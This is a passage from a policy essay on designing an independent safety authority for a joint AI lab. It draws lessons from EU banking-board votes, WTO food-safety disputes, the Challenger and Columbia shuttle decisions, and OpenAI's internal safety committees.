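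But every member of the board ran an authority that might face a similar charge, and so had a reason to require strong grounds for a finding. The panel's vote makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that this influenced them. The panel needed at least four votes to propose a finding, according to the legal text on EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation. Even if the chair was one of the four, at least three national supervisors must have supported the proposal on the panel, and no more than one supported it on the board. The others may have changed their minds after hearing the Danish and Estonian defence. They may also have found it hard to vote against colleagues in front of the whole board.

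In 2021 the European Court of Auditors also reported written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were considering the case. Article 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which set up the agency, already prohibited this. It forbids board members to take instructions from governments, and forbids governments and other bodies to try to influence them. But the auditors pointed out that the agency's procedures did not tell panel members what to do if a colleague approached them. The panel still proposed a finding, so the lobbying's effect on the result is uncertain. The ban gave the auditors a rule to judge the lobbying by, but it might have deterred more if panel members had been required to record every approach.

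Recusal, which means that members with an interest in a case take no part in it, would not have changed the result. Without Denmark and Estonia, the vote would have been eleven to one. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access* also describes how the board found in 2018 that a Maltese authority had broken EU law over Pilatus Bank, even though the member from another Maltese authority took part in the vote.

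Since January 2020, members with a conflict of interest have had to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. Staying out of the discussion may matter more than staying out of the vote. According to the meeting notes reported in Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021), the Danish and Estonian representatives used the debate to attack the legal analysis. They were entitled to present a defence, but they could have done so and then left the room.

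Letting the panel decide would clearly have changed the outcome. It had no members from the two countries under investigation, and it had already reached the opposite conclusion. Recusal can't achieve this when almost everyone on a board has a similar interest, as would happen at an AI lab whenever all its members wanted faster approvals. The EU has since moved some way toward a separate decision-making body. Its new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has an Executive Board as well as a General Board whose members the national governments and EU institutions appoint. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve executive board for future AMLA* reports that European Parliament committees approved the five candidates for the Executive Board after public hearings.

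Recusal would be far more powerful in a lab with weighted votes. Under Forethought's plan, the contractor might well be an American company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the United States had to abstain whenever the council voted on an American company's model, it couldn't cast its 52% of the votes on many of the most important decisions. The statute would then have to require two thirds of the remaining votes, because the other members' 48% could never reach two thirds of all votes, and every American abstention would block the model. The United States would probably refuse to join under either rule. It might be more willing to accept a narrower rule that required recusal only from votes to overturn the authority's stops, where a sponsor's interest is most direct.

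### How can governments correct a bad authority?

Governments can reasonably reply that they need some way to deal with a safety authority that is incompetent, or so cautious that the lab achieves nothing, because the council is responsible for public money. Powerful states may also refuse to join a body they can't control. Forethought notes that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting.

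The chemical weapons treaty had no procedure for removing a director-general, which probably made the conflict worse. The tribunal's exception for grave misconduct is also too narrow for an AI lab, because it would leave an honest but incompetent head in office. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian disarmament group and opposed Bustani's removal, suggested a longer list of grounds: corruption, exceeding legal powers, and ignoring directions from the member states. The last ground would be dangerous for a safety authority because the council could order it to clear a model and then dismiss its head for refusing. A better ground would be repeated failure to apply the written safety standard, with an independent panel judging the evidence within a few weeks.

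Most mistakes wouldn't require dismissing the head. The council can overturn a false stop by supermajority and record its reasons, while the head stays in office. A single non-renewable term would also help, by limiting how long a bad head can stay and leaving governments no reappointment to bargain with. Bustani's term was renewable, and by his own account the United States had proposed his early renewal.

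The lab would also need to decide in advance who takes over if the head is suspended or removed. After Bustani was dismissed, his deputy, John Gee, became acting head of the OPCW. According to an American official quoted by Brugger, Bustani's attempt to remove Gee had finally turned Washington against him. If a government can choose the deputy, it may only need to have the head suspended temporarily to get the decision it wants.

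## How do trade tribunals tell a safety measure from protectionism?

Governments often block imports on health grounds, and some of these bans protect domestic producers more than they protect health. A tribunal reviewing such a ban has much the same problem as someone reviewing a safety authority's stop. The danger may be real, or a competitor may want a delay. Direct evidence of motive is rare, so trade tribunals mostly check whether a government's reasons fit what it did.

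The rules are in the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)*. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is where governments agree trade rules and settle disputes about them. Sanitary and phytosanitary measures protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Six provisions matter most here:

- **Article 2.2:** a measure must have sufficient scientific evidence behind it and go no further than necessary.
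- **Article 2.3:** a government must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions, or between imports and its own products, and must not use health as a disguise for restricting trade.
- **Article 5.1:** a government must base its measure on an assessment of the risks.
- **Article 5.5:** a government must not accept very different levels of risk in comparable situations, if the difference is arbitrary and results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
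- **Article 5.6:** a measure must not restrict trade more than required. It breaks this rule only if another measure is reasonably available, gives the protection the government wants, and restricts trade significantly less.
- **Article 5.7:** when the evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on what it knows, but must look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

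Each government decides how much risk it will accept, and may choose zero. The tribunals check only whether the measure makes sense given that choice. A panel hears the case first, and the complaining government must present enough evidence to require a response from the other side. Until 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal.

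### Australia's ban on Canadian salmon

Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen Canadian salmon, citing 24 diseases that might spread to its own fish. In May 1995, a draft official risk analysis recommended allowing imports of ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions. The final version, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban. According to the Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement*, Canada complained that Australia had backtracked. A panel ruled in Canada's favour in June 1998, and Australia appealed but lost on most points.

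The WTO Appellate Body began with the risk analysis. It held that this kind of assessment must identify the diseases and the harm they could do, and evaluate how likely they are to arrive and spread, with and without each possible safeguard. The likelihood can be expressed in words rather than numbers, and the risk need not reach any minimum size. Australia's final report still failed because parts of it offered only "general and vague statements of mere possibility". One of the panel's scientific advisers thought the draft was more useful. It had weighed the data and concluded that the risk was negligible, whereas the final report gave more weight to the unknowns.

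The judges then compared salmon with other fish. Australia allowed imports of frozen bait herring and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that these were at least as risky as the salmon. Australia argued that the cases were comparable only if both the diseases and their consequences were similar. The Appellate Body held that one shared disease of concern was enough.

Unequal treatment could still be an honest mistake, so the panel looked for what it called "warning signals" of protectionism. It found three: the difference in treatment was arbitrary, it was large (a ban on one side and tolerance on the other), and Australia had no proper risk assessment. The panel also noted the unexplained change between the draft and the final report, which it thought "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect Australian salmon producers. It doubted, too, that Australia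 controlled the movement of salmon products within the country as strictly as it controlled imports.

The Appellate Body agreed that these factors together showed a disguised restriction on trade, but it gave some more weight than others. It rejected one further factor that only repeated the point about arbitrary treatment, and it gave little weight to the doubts about domestic controls because the panel had not established the facts. It agreed with the panel that the change from draft to final report was relevant but not sufficient. This seems right, since circulating drafts would have little point if nobody could change them. A safety authority's drafts could also be useful evidence, provided someone asks why the text changed.

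Canada did less well in arguing that a milder measure would have been enough, partly because of the same poor risk analysis that had lost Australia another argument. Australia's final report had listed five options, from heat treatment to simply gutting the fish, without properly comparing how well they worked. The panel had also applied the wrong standard. The Appellate Body therefore couldn't tell whether any milder option would give Australia the protection it wanted, and left the question open.

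### Beef hormones and bird flu

The European Communities (now the EU) banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, pointing out that Europe allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox, a growth promoter that can itself cause cancer. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body agreed that this difference in treatment was unjustifiable, but reversed the panel's finding that it amounted to disguised protectionism.

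The ban on the hormones also applied to European farmers, so it did not simply exclude foreign competitors. The legislative record showed deep public anxiety about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs. The panel had stressed other motives, such as reducing Europe's beef surplus, but the Appellate Body gave these less importance. It also held that a large difference in treatment, even an unjustifiable one, does not by itself prove protectionism.

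The ban was still unlawful under Article 5.1, because Europe had no risk assessment that reasonably supported it. Reviewers could likewise overturn an AI lab's badly reasoned stop without accusing anyone of capture, which would make honest mistakes easier to correct.

However, equal rules do not fully prove good faith. The panel had noted that before the ban, European farmers treated far fewer cattle with hormones than North American farmers did, so the same rule cost foreign producers more. Similarly, a member state could propose that the lab ban a training method for everyone, knowing that only a rival's contractor relied on it.

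India's restrictions on American poultry and eggs, which date from 2007 and which India said were meant to keep out bird flu, were more openly unequal. The panel found that India discriminated between imported and domestic products although conditions in India and the exporting countries were similar, according to Law Senate's *Indian Avian Flu Import Ban Violates SPS Agreement*. India also banned imports from entire countries, even when some regions were free of the disease, as FoodNavigator-Asia's *WTO challenges India’s poultry and pig import bans* (2015) reports. The Appellate Body largely upheld the ruling against India in June 2015 and agreed that the United States had identified less restrictive alternatives.

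A lab's equivalent of a country-wide ban would be suspending all of one country's projects because one model failed a test. This might be justified if the projects shared a cause of danger, such as a contractor with poor security, but the authority should have to name that cause.

### Fish from Fukushima

South Korea required extra tests on Japanese food after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. In 2013 it added more tests and banned fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan argued that Korea could simply test for radioactive caesium and reject anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram. The panel found that this would keep Korean consumers' yearly dose from food below 1 millisievert, even if they ate nothing but Japanese food. It ruled that the 2013 measures, except the ban on Pacific cod from two prefectures, were excessive when Korea adopted them. The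 earlier measures were not excessive when adopted, but all of the measures were excessive by the time of the case. The panel also found that they discriminated against Japan.

The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) reversed both findings. Korea had described its aim in three parts: to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment, to keep it as low as reasonably achievable, and to keep the dose below 1 millisievert. The panel had accepted this description but then concentrated on the dose limit. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have tested Japan's alternative against all three parts, or explained why some of them did not count.

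In judging discrimination, the panel had relied on the contamination measured in food. The Appellate Body said the panel should also have considered conditions in Japan that might contaminate food later, even if samples did not yet show it. The same reasoning makes sense for AI, because two models with identical test scores are not alike if thieves could easily steal one from a badly secured data centre.

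The judges upheld findings that Korea had failed to publish its measures properly, but Japan won little else. They did not find that Korea's restrictions were justified, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the judges had failed to resolve the dispute. Brewster and Fischer, a legal scholar and an economist, attribute Korea's victory to procedure.

A lab could easily write a safety standard like Korea's, with a measurable threshold and a general duty to keep risk as low as reasonably achievable. The general duty is useful because tests miss things. But a government that wanted to delay a rival could always argue that the risk might be a little lower. The standard should therefore specify how reviewers decide whether a model meets the general duty, and whether a model that meets the threshold can still fail.

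### A food standard that passed by two votes

The tests described so far compare a decision with a standard, but governments can also fight over the standard itself. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body in which states vote, sets international food standards. In July 2012 it considered residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs grow faster and leaner. Independent experts had concluded that the proposed limits were safe, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The EU's risk assessors had found too little data to propose any limit, as the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) explains.

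The American delegate's report (US Department of Agriculture, 2012) describes three votes. At the EU's request, the commission agreed by 92 to 41 to hold a secret ballot. It then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the final vote would have been a tie.

A vote this close is rare at Codex, which adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, according to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*. Meat exporters had wanted the limits for years, because an international standard makes it easier to challenge a stricter national rule at the WTO. Their commercial interest doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The United States thought the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns rather than science.

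The vote does show how a narrow majority of states can settle a disputed safety question for later cases. In an AI lab, a government that could not influence the authority's decisions might try to change the standard the authority applies. Reviewers who only checked whether decisions followed the standard would then find nothing wrong. The council should at least have to publish the expert advice beside any change it makes to the standard. A secret ballot would protect small countries from retaliation but also hide votes cast for commercial reasons.

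### Slow rulings and an empty tribunal

Trade disputes take years. Canada requested talks with Australia about salmon in October 1995, and WTO members adopted the ruling in November 1998, according to the Australian foreign ministry's page *Australia*. A letter in the Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* (2000) shows that the two countries reached their final settlement only in May 2000. The hormones case lasted even longer. Ten years after its first ruling in that case, the Appellate Body could not decide whether Europe's revised ban complied with the rules, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

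The Appellate Body was supposed to finish an appeal within 60 days, or 90 at most. The Korean appeal took a year, partly because of vacancies and a staff shortage. Meanwhile, the challenged measure usually stays in force, so delay helps the government that imposed it.

The situation has become worse because the United States has refused to agree to new appointments to the Appellate Body, which need the consent of every WTO member. All seven seats are now empty. An EU (2026) statement dates the loss of guaranteed, binding two-stage dispute settlement to 11 December 2019. The Appellate Body issued its last report in June 2020, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade talks.

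Panels still hear cases, and *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (WTO, 2026) reports that Brazil asked for one in November 2026 to examine new American duties. But unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure, the loser can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a tribunal that has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at the same meeting the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the vacancies. By June it had done so 98 times.

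The United States says its fundamental concerns about the system remain unaddressed (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). WTO members are also discussing wider reforms, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) gave a pessimistic assessment in late October.

Whatever the merits of the American complaints, a lab should not let one government empty its appeal panel. Panel members could stay until they are replaced, and the council could fill vacancies by majority vote. The lab would also need to give the panel a deadline measured in days and have a rule for what happens if the panel misses it.

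### What could an AI lab borrow?

Written risk assessment would be the easiest part of trade law to copy. Within a few days of stopping a run, the authority would have to identify the danger, evaluate how serious it is, and explain how each available safeguard would change it. The authority might be unable to estimate how likely a new kind of model is to help someone make a weapon. Trade law partly addresses this problem by requiring less for some risks. A government must evaluate the likelihood of harm from animal and plant diseases, but only the potential for harm from contaminants in food. The lower requirement seems better suited to the most dangerous AI capabilities, although it would also allow more unjustified stops.

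Comparing like cases would be harder, because a lab may have only a handful of large models. The salmon ruling helps a little. If one shared danger is enough to make two cases comparable, reviewers could compare a language model that the authority had stopped with a biology model it had cleared, provided both could help design a pathogen. They could also ask whether the government demanding the stop imposes similar limits on its own companies. But the authority might treat a later model more strictly because its tests had improved or the model was much more capable. A difference between two decisions would therefore justify asking for an explanation, but it would be only weak evidence of bias.

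The rule about milder measures would be valuable when a stop is expensive. If a half-trained model gave worrying answers about pathogens, management might propose to continue training while restricting access to the model and tightening security. Under a rule like Article 5.6, the authority would have to accept this if the safeguards were available, met the lab's safety standard and caused significantly less disruption. If they met the standard only on optimistic assumptions, the stop would remain in force. The authority should have to record its view of each alternative, because otherwise a reviewer would be unable to rule on them, as the judges were in the salmon case.

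Article 5.7 suggests a way to handle urgent warnings, such as a tip from an intelligence service that someone has tampered with a run. The authority could order a short pause on limited evidence, list the tests it needs, and set a date for review. The end of the pause should not automatically clear the run, because management could then get clearance by delivering the test results late.

None of these rules would do much about false clearances, because exporters complain when a country shuts them out and have no reason to complain that its rules are too lax. In the salmon case, the comparison with bait herring could equally have meant that Australia was careless about herring. Australia could have removed the inconsistency by restricting herring as well, but Canada wanted to sell salmon and had no reason to ask for that.

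A lab that copied the trade system would have the same gap. The sponsors of a stopped project would appeal, but nobody would appeal against an approval, so the authority would soon learn that only stopping projects causes trouble. To balance this, the lab could allow member states and the authority's own reviewers to challenge an approval that its written assessment does not support. Rival governments would sometimes abuse this right to cause delay, so the appeal panel would need the power to dismiss weak challenges quickly.

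## How did schedule pressure defeat safety objections at NASA?

Trade tribunals mostly hear complaints about governments that block too much, but the managers of an AI lab would more often want the safety authority to approve too much. The two space shuttle accidents are unusually well-documented examples of how that can happen. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003. Both times, engineers had raised concerns about the part that failed, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, had gone ahead.

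### The O-rings

A failed joint in the right-hand booster rocket destroyed Challenger, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

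According to the Rogers Commission's history of the joint, neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but NASA flew it anyway. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with an O-ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that this kind of damage could reach 0.090 inches at most, and found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA relied on that 5% margin to keep flying.

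In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, because the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Much of the paperwork still listed a backup until after the accident. In April 1985, an O-ring in a similar joint at the rocket's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He also had the authority to waive it, and did so for the next six flights.

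Cold made the problem worse. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. A real joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the test, the rubber kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

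The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the damage seemed less worrying on the next flight.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening they presented their concerns to Marshall's managers by telephone. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from participants' testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, gave the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.

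The engineers' case had weaknesses. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who knew the seals best, couldn't quantify the risk. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could only reply that the damage on the cold flight was much worse.

Stronger evidence was available, but nobody had compiled it. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. After the accident, the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

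Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's objections. Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch then just by repeating its advice.

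Instead, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately with colleagues, and they took half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer argued for it. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. The most senior of them, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. When Mulloy's boss at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke up.

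Lund later said that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motor was ready to fly. That evening its engineers were trying to show that the motor would fail, and they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

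The next morning Rockwell, the orbiter's main contractor, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight with ice on the launch pad, because nobody had launched in such conditions before. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but here too NASA seemed to want proof of danger before it would delay the launch.

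### What higher officials were not told

Approval for a launch passed from the contractors to the project managers at Marshall, then to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not learn of Thiokol's objection before the launch.

They could easily have learned of it. At about 11:30 that night, soon after the teleconference ended, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that the seals were a matter for his own level of management, because Thiokol had resolved the issue and the launch would not break any formal rule.

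Earlier warnings had lost detail in the same way as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing on the seals listed cold as a risk, but by the headquarters review it had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Headquarters never heard about the launch constraint or the waivers either.

In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission later found that this history was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But Thiokol and Marshall also said in the briefing that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued.

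Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the temperature problem, but that is easy to say after an accident. Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol the night before the launch, which is better evidence that the objection could have stopped it.

NASA had few safety staff, and nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission found that one person in the headquarters safety office spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development and whose deputy was Hardy.

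### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, but this did not prevent a second accident. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit but never got them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam.

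NASA managers were working to launch Node 2, a module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, a deadline the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called artificial. According to a passage from the board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the White House and Congress had put NASA on probation, and its new leaders saw an on-time launch as proof that their approach was working. They dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet. Treating the foam strike as a threat to the crew might have forced them to ground the fleet and miss the date, so they had a reason to see it as something to repair after landing.

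Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). If both groups were honest, the managers were creating pressure they didn't notice. An AI lab's council would therefore learn little by asking the director whether the safety reviewers felt rushed.

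Despite the new safety office, safety staff at lower levels still depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

### How did the pressure work?

The two accidents involved shared goals, control of information and schedule pressure, three mechanisms that would also be available to the managers of an AI lab. These often occur together, but each can do damage on its own.

Safety objections can fail when the people who should raise them also want the project to go ahead. Lund's reversal is the clearest example. He had heard all of the engineers' evidence and had presented their conclusion himself an hour or two earlier, so more information would not have helped him. But he was also an officer of a company whose customer badly wanted a different answer. The head of a lab's safety authority would be in the same position if their bonus or next job depended on the lab's success.

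Controlling information can prevent objections even from people who would have raised them. Aldrich was responsible for the shuttle and had good reason to care about a seal that could destroy it, but no one raised the seal problem with him in the late-night call. This can happen without anyone lying. The Rogers Commission says of an earlier briefing about the seals that Moore "was not being intentionally deceived" but "was obviously misled".

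Schedule pressure makes delay seem worse than it is, as Mulloy's remark about April shows. That afternoon, Thiokol had first suggested waiting until about noon or later the next day, which would have barely affected NASA's schedule. But a general rule against launching below 53°F could have stopped launches every winter. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA had managed nine flights in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The managers of an AI lab might likewise accept a two-day pause but fight hard if the reason for it would also apply to their next three models.

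A tight schedule also leaves less time for checking. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger's flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle also came back with O-ring damage, but too late for the reviewers to consider it.

The commission questioned everyone who played a key role in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, thought that Congress and the administration had contributed to the pressure by supporting the ambitious flight rate. Both findings can be true, because managers who have already accepted an unrealistic schedule can feel pressure to launch without anyone outside the agency intervening before a particular flight.

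### Was it a mistake or a choice?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct. She rejects the usual story that NASA's managers knowingly overrode the engineers to protect the schedule and the budget. Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes her refutation of this "amoral calculation" story as central to her argument.

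Vaughan's alternative is the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. In each cycle at NASA, a flight produced a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next time, everyone compared the new damage with what they had accepted before instead of with the original design, in which gas was never supposed to reach the rings, and no single step looked reckless. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) notes that Vaughan also blames the way different parts of NASA kept knowledge to themselves.

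Other accounts put more weight on managers' choices. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to prevent a predictable accident because they did not tell senior officials or act quickly.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before 1986 very well. Thiokol itself told NASA in 1985 that the condition of the seals was "not desirable but is acceptable". In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring project managers to report flight safety problems to the programme manager's level. The director of safety at the Johnson Space Center had proposed that change to streamline the system, so a plot seems unlikely. The Columbia accident also supports Vaughan, because a similar pattern returned 17 years later under new leadership. The Columbia Accident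 Investigation Board reports that Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both inquiries, noticed "echoes" of the first accident in the second.

The explanation fits the teleconference less well. By then, NASA's main argument for tolerating O-ring damage was that it fell within past experience. The engineers were only asking to stay within that experience, and the managers refused. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said he could understand why NASA questioned the engineers' 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature anyone claimed the motor was qualified for. (Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the fuel, which was warmer.) The managers probably believed the joint would hold, but they still pressed for a launch in conditions nobody had tried.

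If capture requires intent and Vaughan is right, there was no capture in the years when NASA came to accept burned O-rings, because nobody intended it. The teleconference comes closer, since Marshall's managers deliberately argued against the advice they had received, but challenging a contractor's data is part of a manager's job. Mulloy also decided not to tell Aldrich about the seals, apparently because he thought the matter was settled.

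A presidential commission with sworn testimony could not settle these questions of motive to everyone's satisfaction, and an AI lab's council might have only a week to decide. The council should therefore consider intent when it decides whether to discipline a manager, but not when it decides whether an approval still stands. If the safety authority approved a training run without seeing an important test result, it should review the run again, even if the omission was innocent. It should compare each model with the original safety standard as well as the last model it approved, because otherwise the standard could loosen a little with each approval.

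### Would a veto have saved Challenger?

Even with the power to veto the launch, NASA's safety staff would almost certainly have approved it if they had relied on the official records.

At readiness reviews, a representative of Marshall's own quality staff told managers which problems were still open, so that nobody could overlook them. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he had done it "because I was asked to do it", as Marshall wanted to clear old problems off its list. Mulloy testified that he rejected the request. But the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem as closed by mistake, so the quality representative raised no warning, and an official with a veto who relied on the same database would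 have had no reason to use the veto.

Inviting the safety staff to the teleconference would have helped more, because they would have heard the engineers' first recommendation directly. Even then, Marshall's head of quality would have had to veto a launch that his boss's deputy was arguing for.

Thiokol also had something close to a veto already, since Hardy had said he would not go against its advice. But this made Thiokol's managers the people to persuade, and within an hour or so they had withdrawn the engineers' objection. Kilminster then signed a fax recommending launch. In an AI lab, this would be captured assent, meaning an approval that the authority would not have given without pressure or filtered information. The fax looked like any other approval, and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who saw it early the next morning, testified that it was one reason he did not pass on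 Thiokol's original concern.

A lab could make a veto harder to defeat by sending the evaluators' first findings to the safety authority and the director at the same time. If the evaluators later changed their conclusion, the authority would see both versions and could ask why. The rules should also require a run to stop when the evidence is inconclusive, so that nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous. This would stop some safe runs, and management would have a legitimate complaint if the authority took weeks to clear them.

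A well-staffed safety office with a veto might have done the most good in August 1985, when headquarters had the history of O-ring damage and no countdown was under way. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between booster segments, but from the tenth flight onward more than half did. Marshall's head of quality later admitted that the trend would have been obvious if anyone had assembled the data. The office's staff would still have needed the nerve to ground the shuttle over a part that had never caused an accident, and to defend that decision to a Congress that expected more flights every year.

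## Do safety bodies inside AI companies face the same pressure?

AI companies already have bodies that do part of what a joint lab's safety authority would do. Staff test each new model for dangerous abilities, a committee reviews the results, and someone decides whether to release the model. This work is more like the authority's than anything at NASA was, and launches are more frequent.

### Who can stop a release?

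At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has become dangerously capable and whether its safeguards are good enough, but it only makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision and appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Management can also decide without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Management can therefore overrule the group, or replace its members within a year, without breaking any rule.

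OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to these arrangements. The arrangements may change, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the older policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' interests.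 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from critics at Not for Private Gain, calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

The committee was less independent at first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI formed it weeks after Altman had dismantled an earlier safety team. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It is mildly encouraging that OpenAI appointed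 someone who would say so publicly.

However, at the time of the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but its own directors would have been removing themselves from the company's board.

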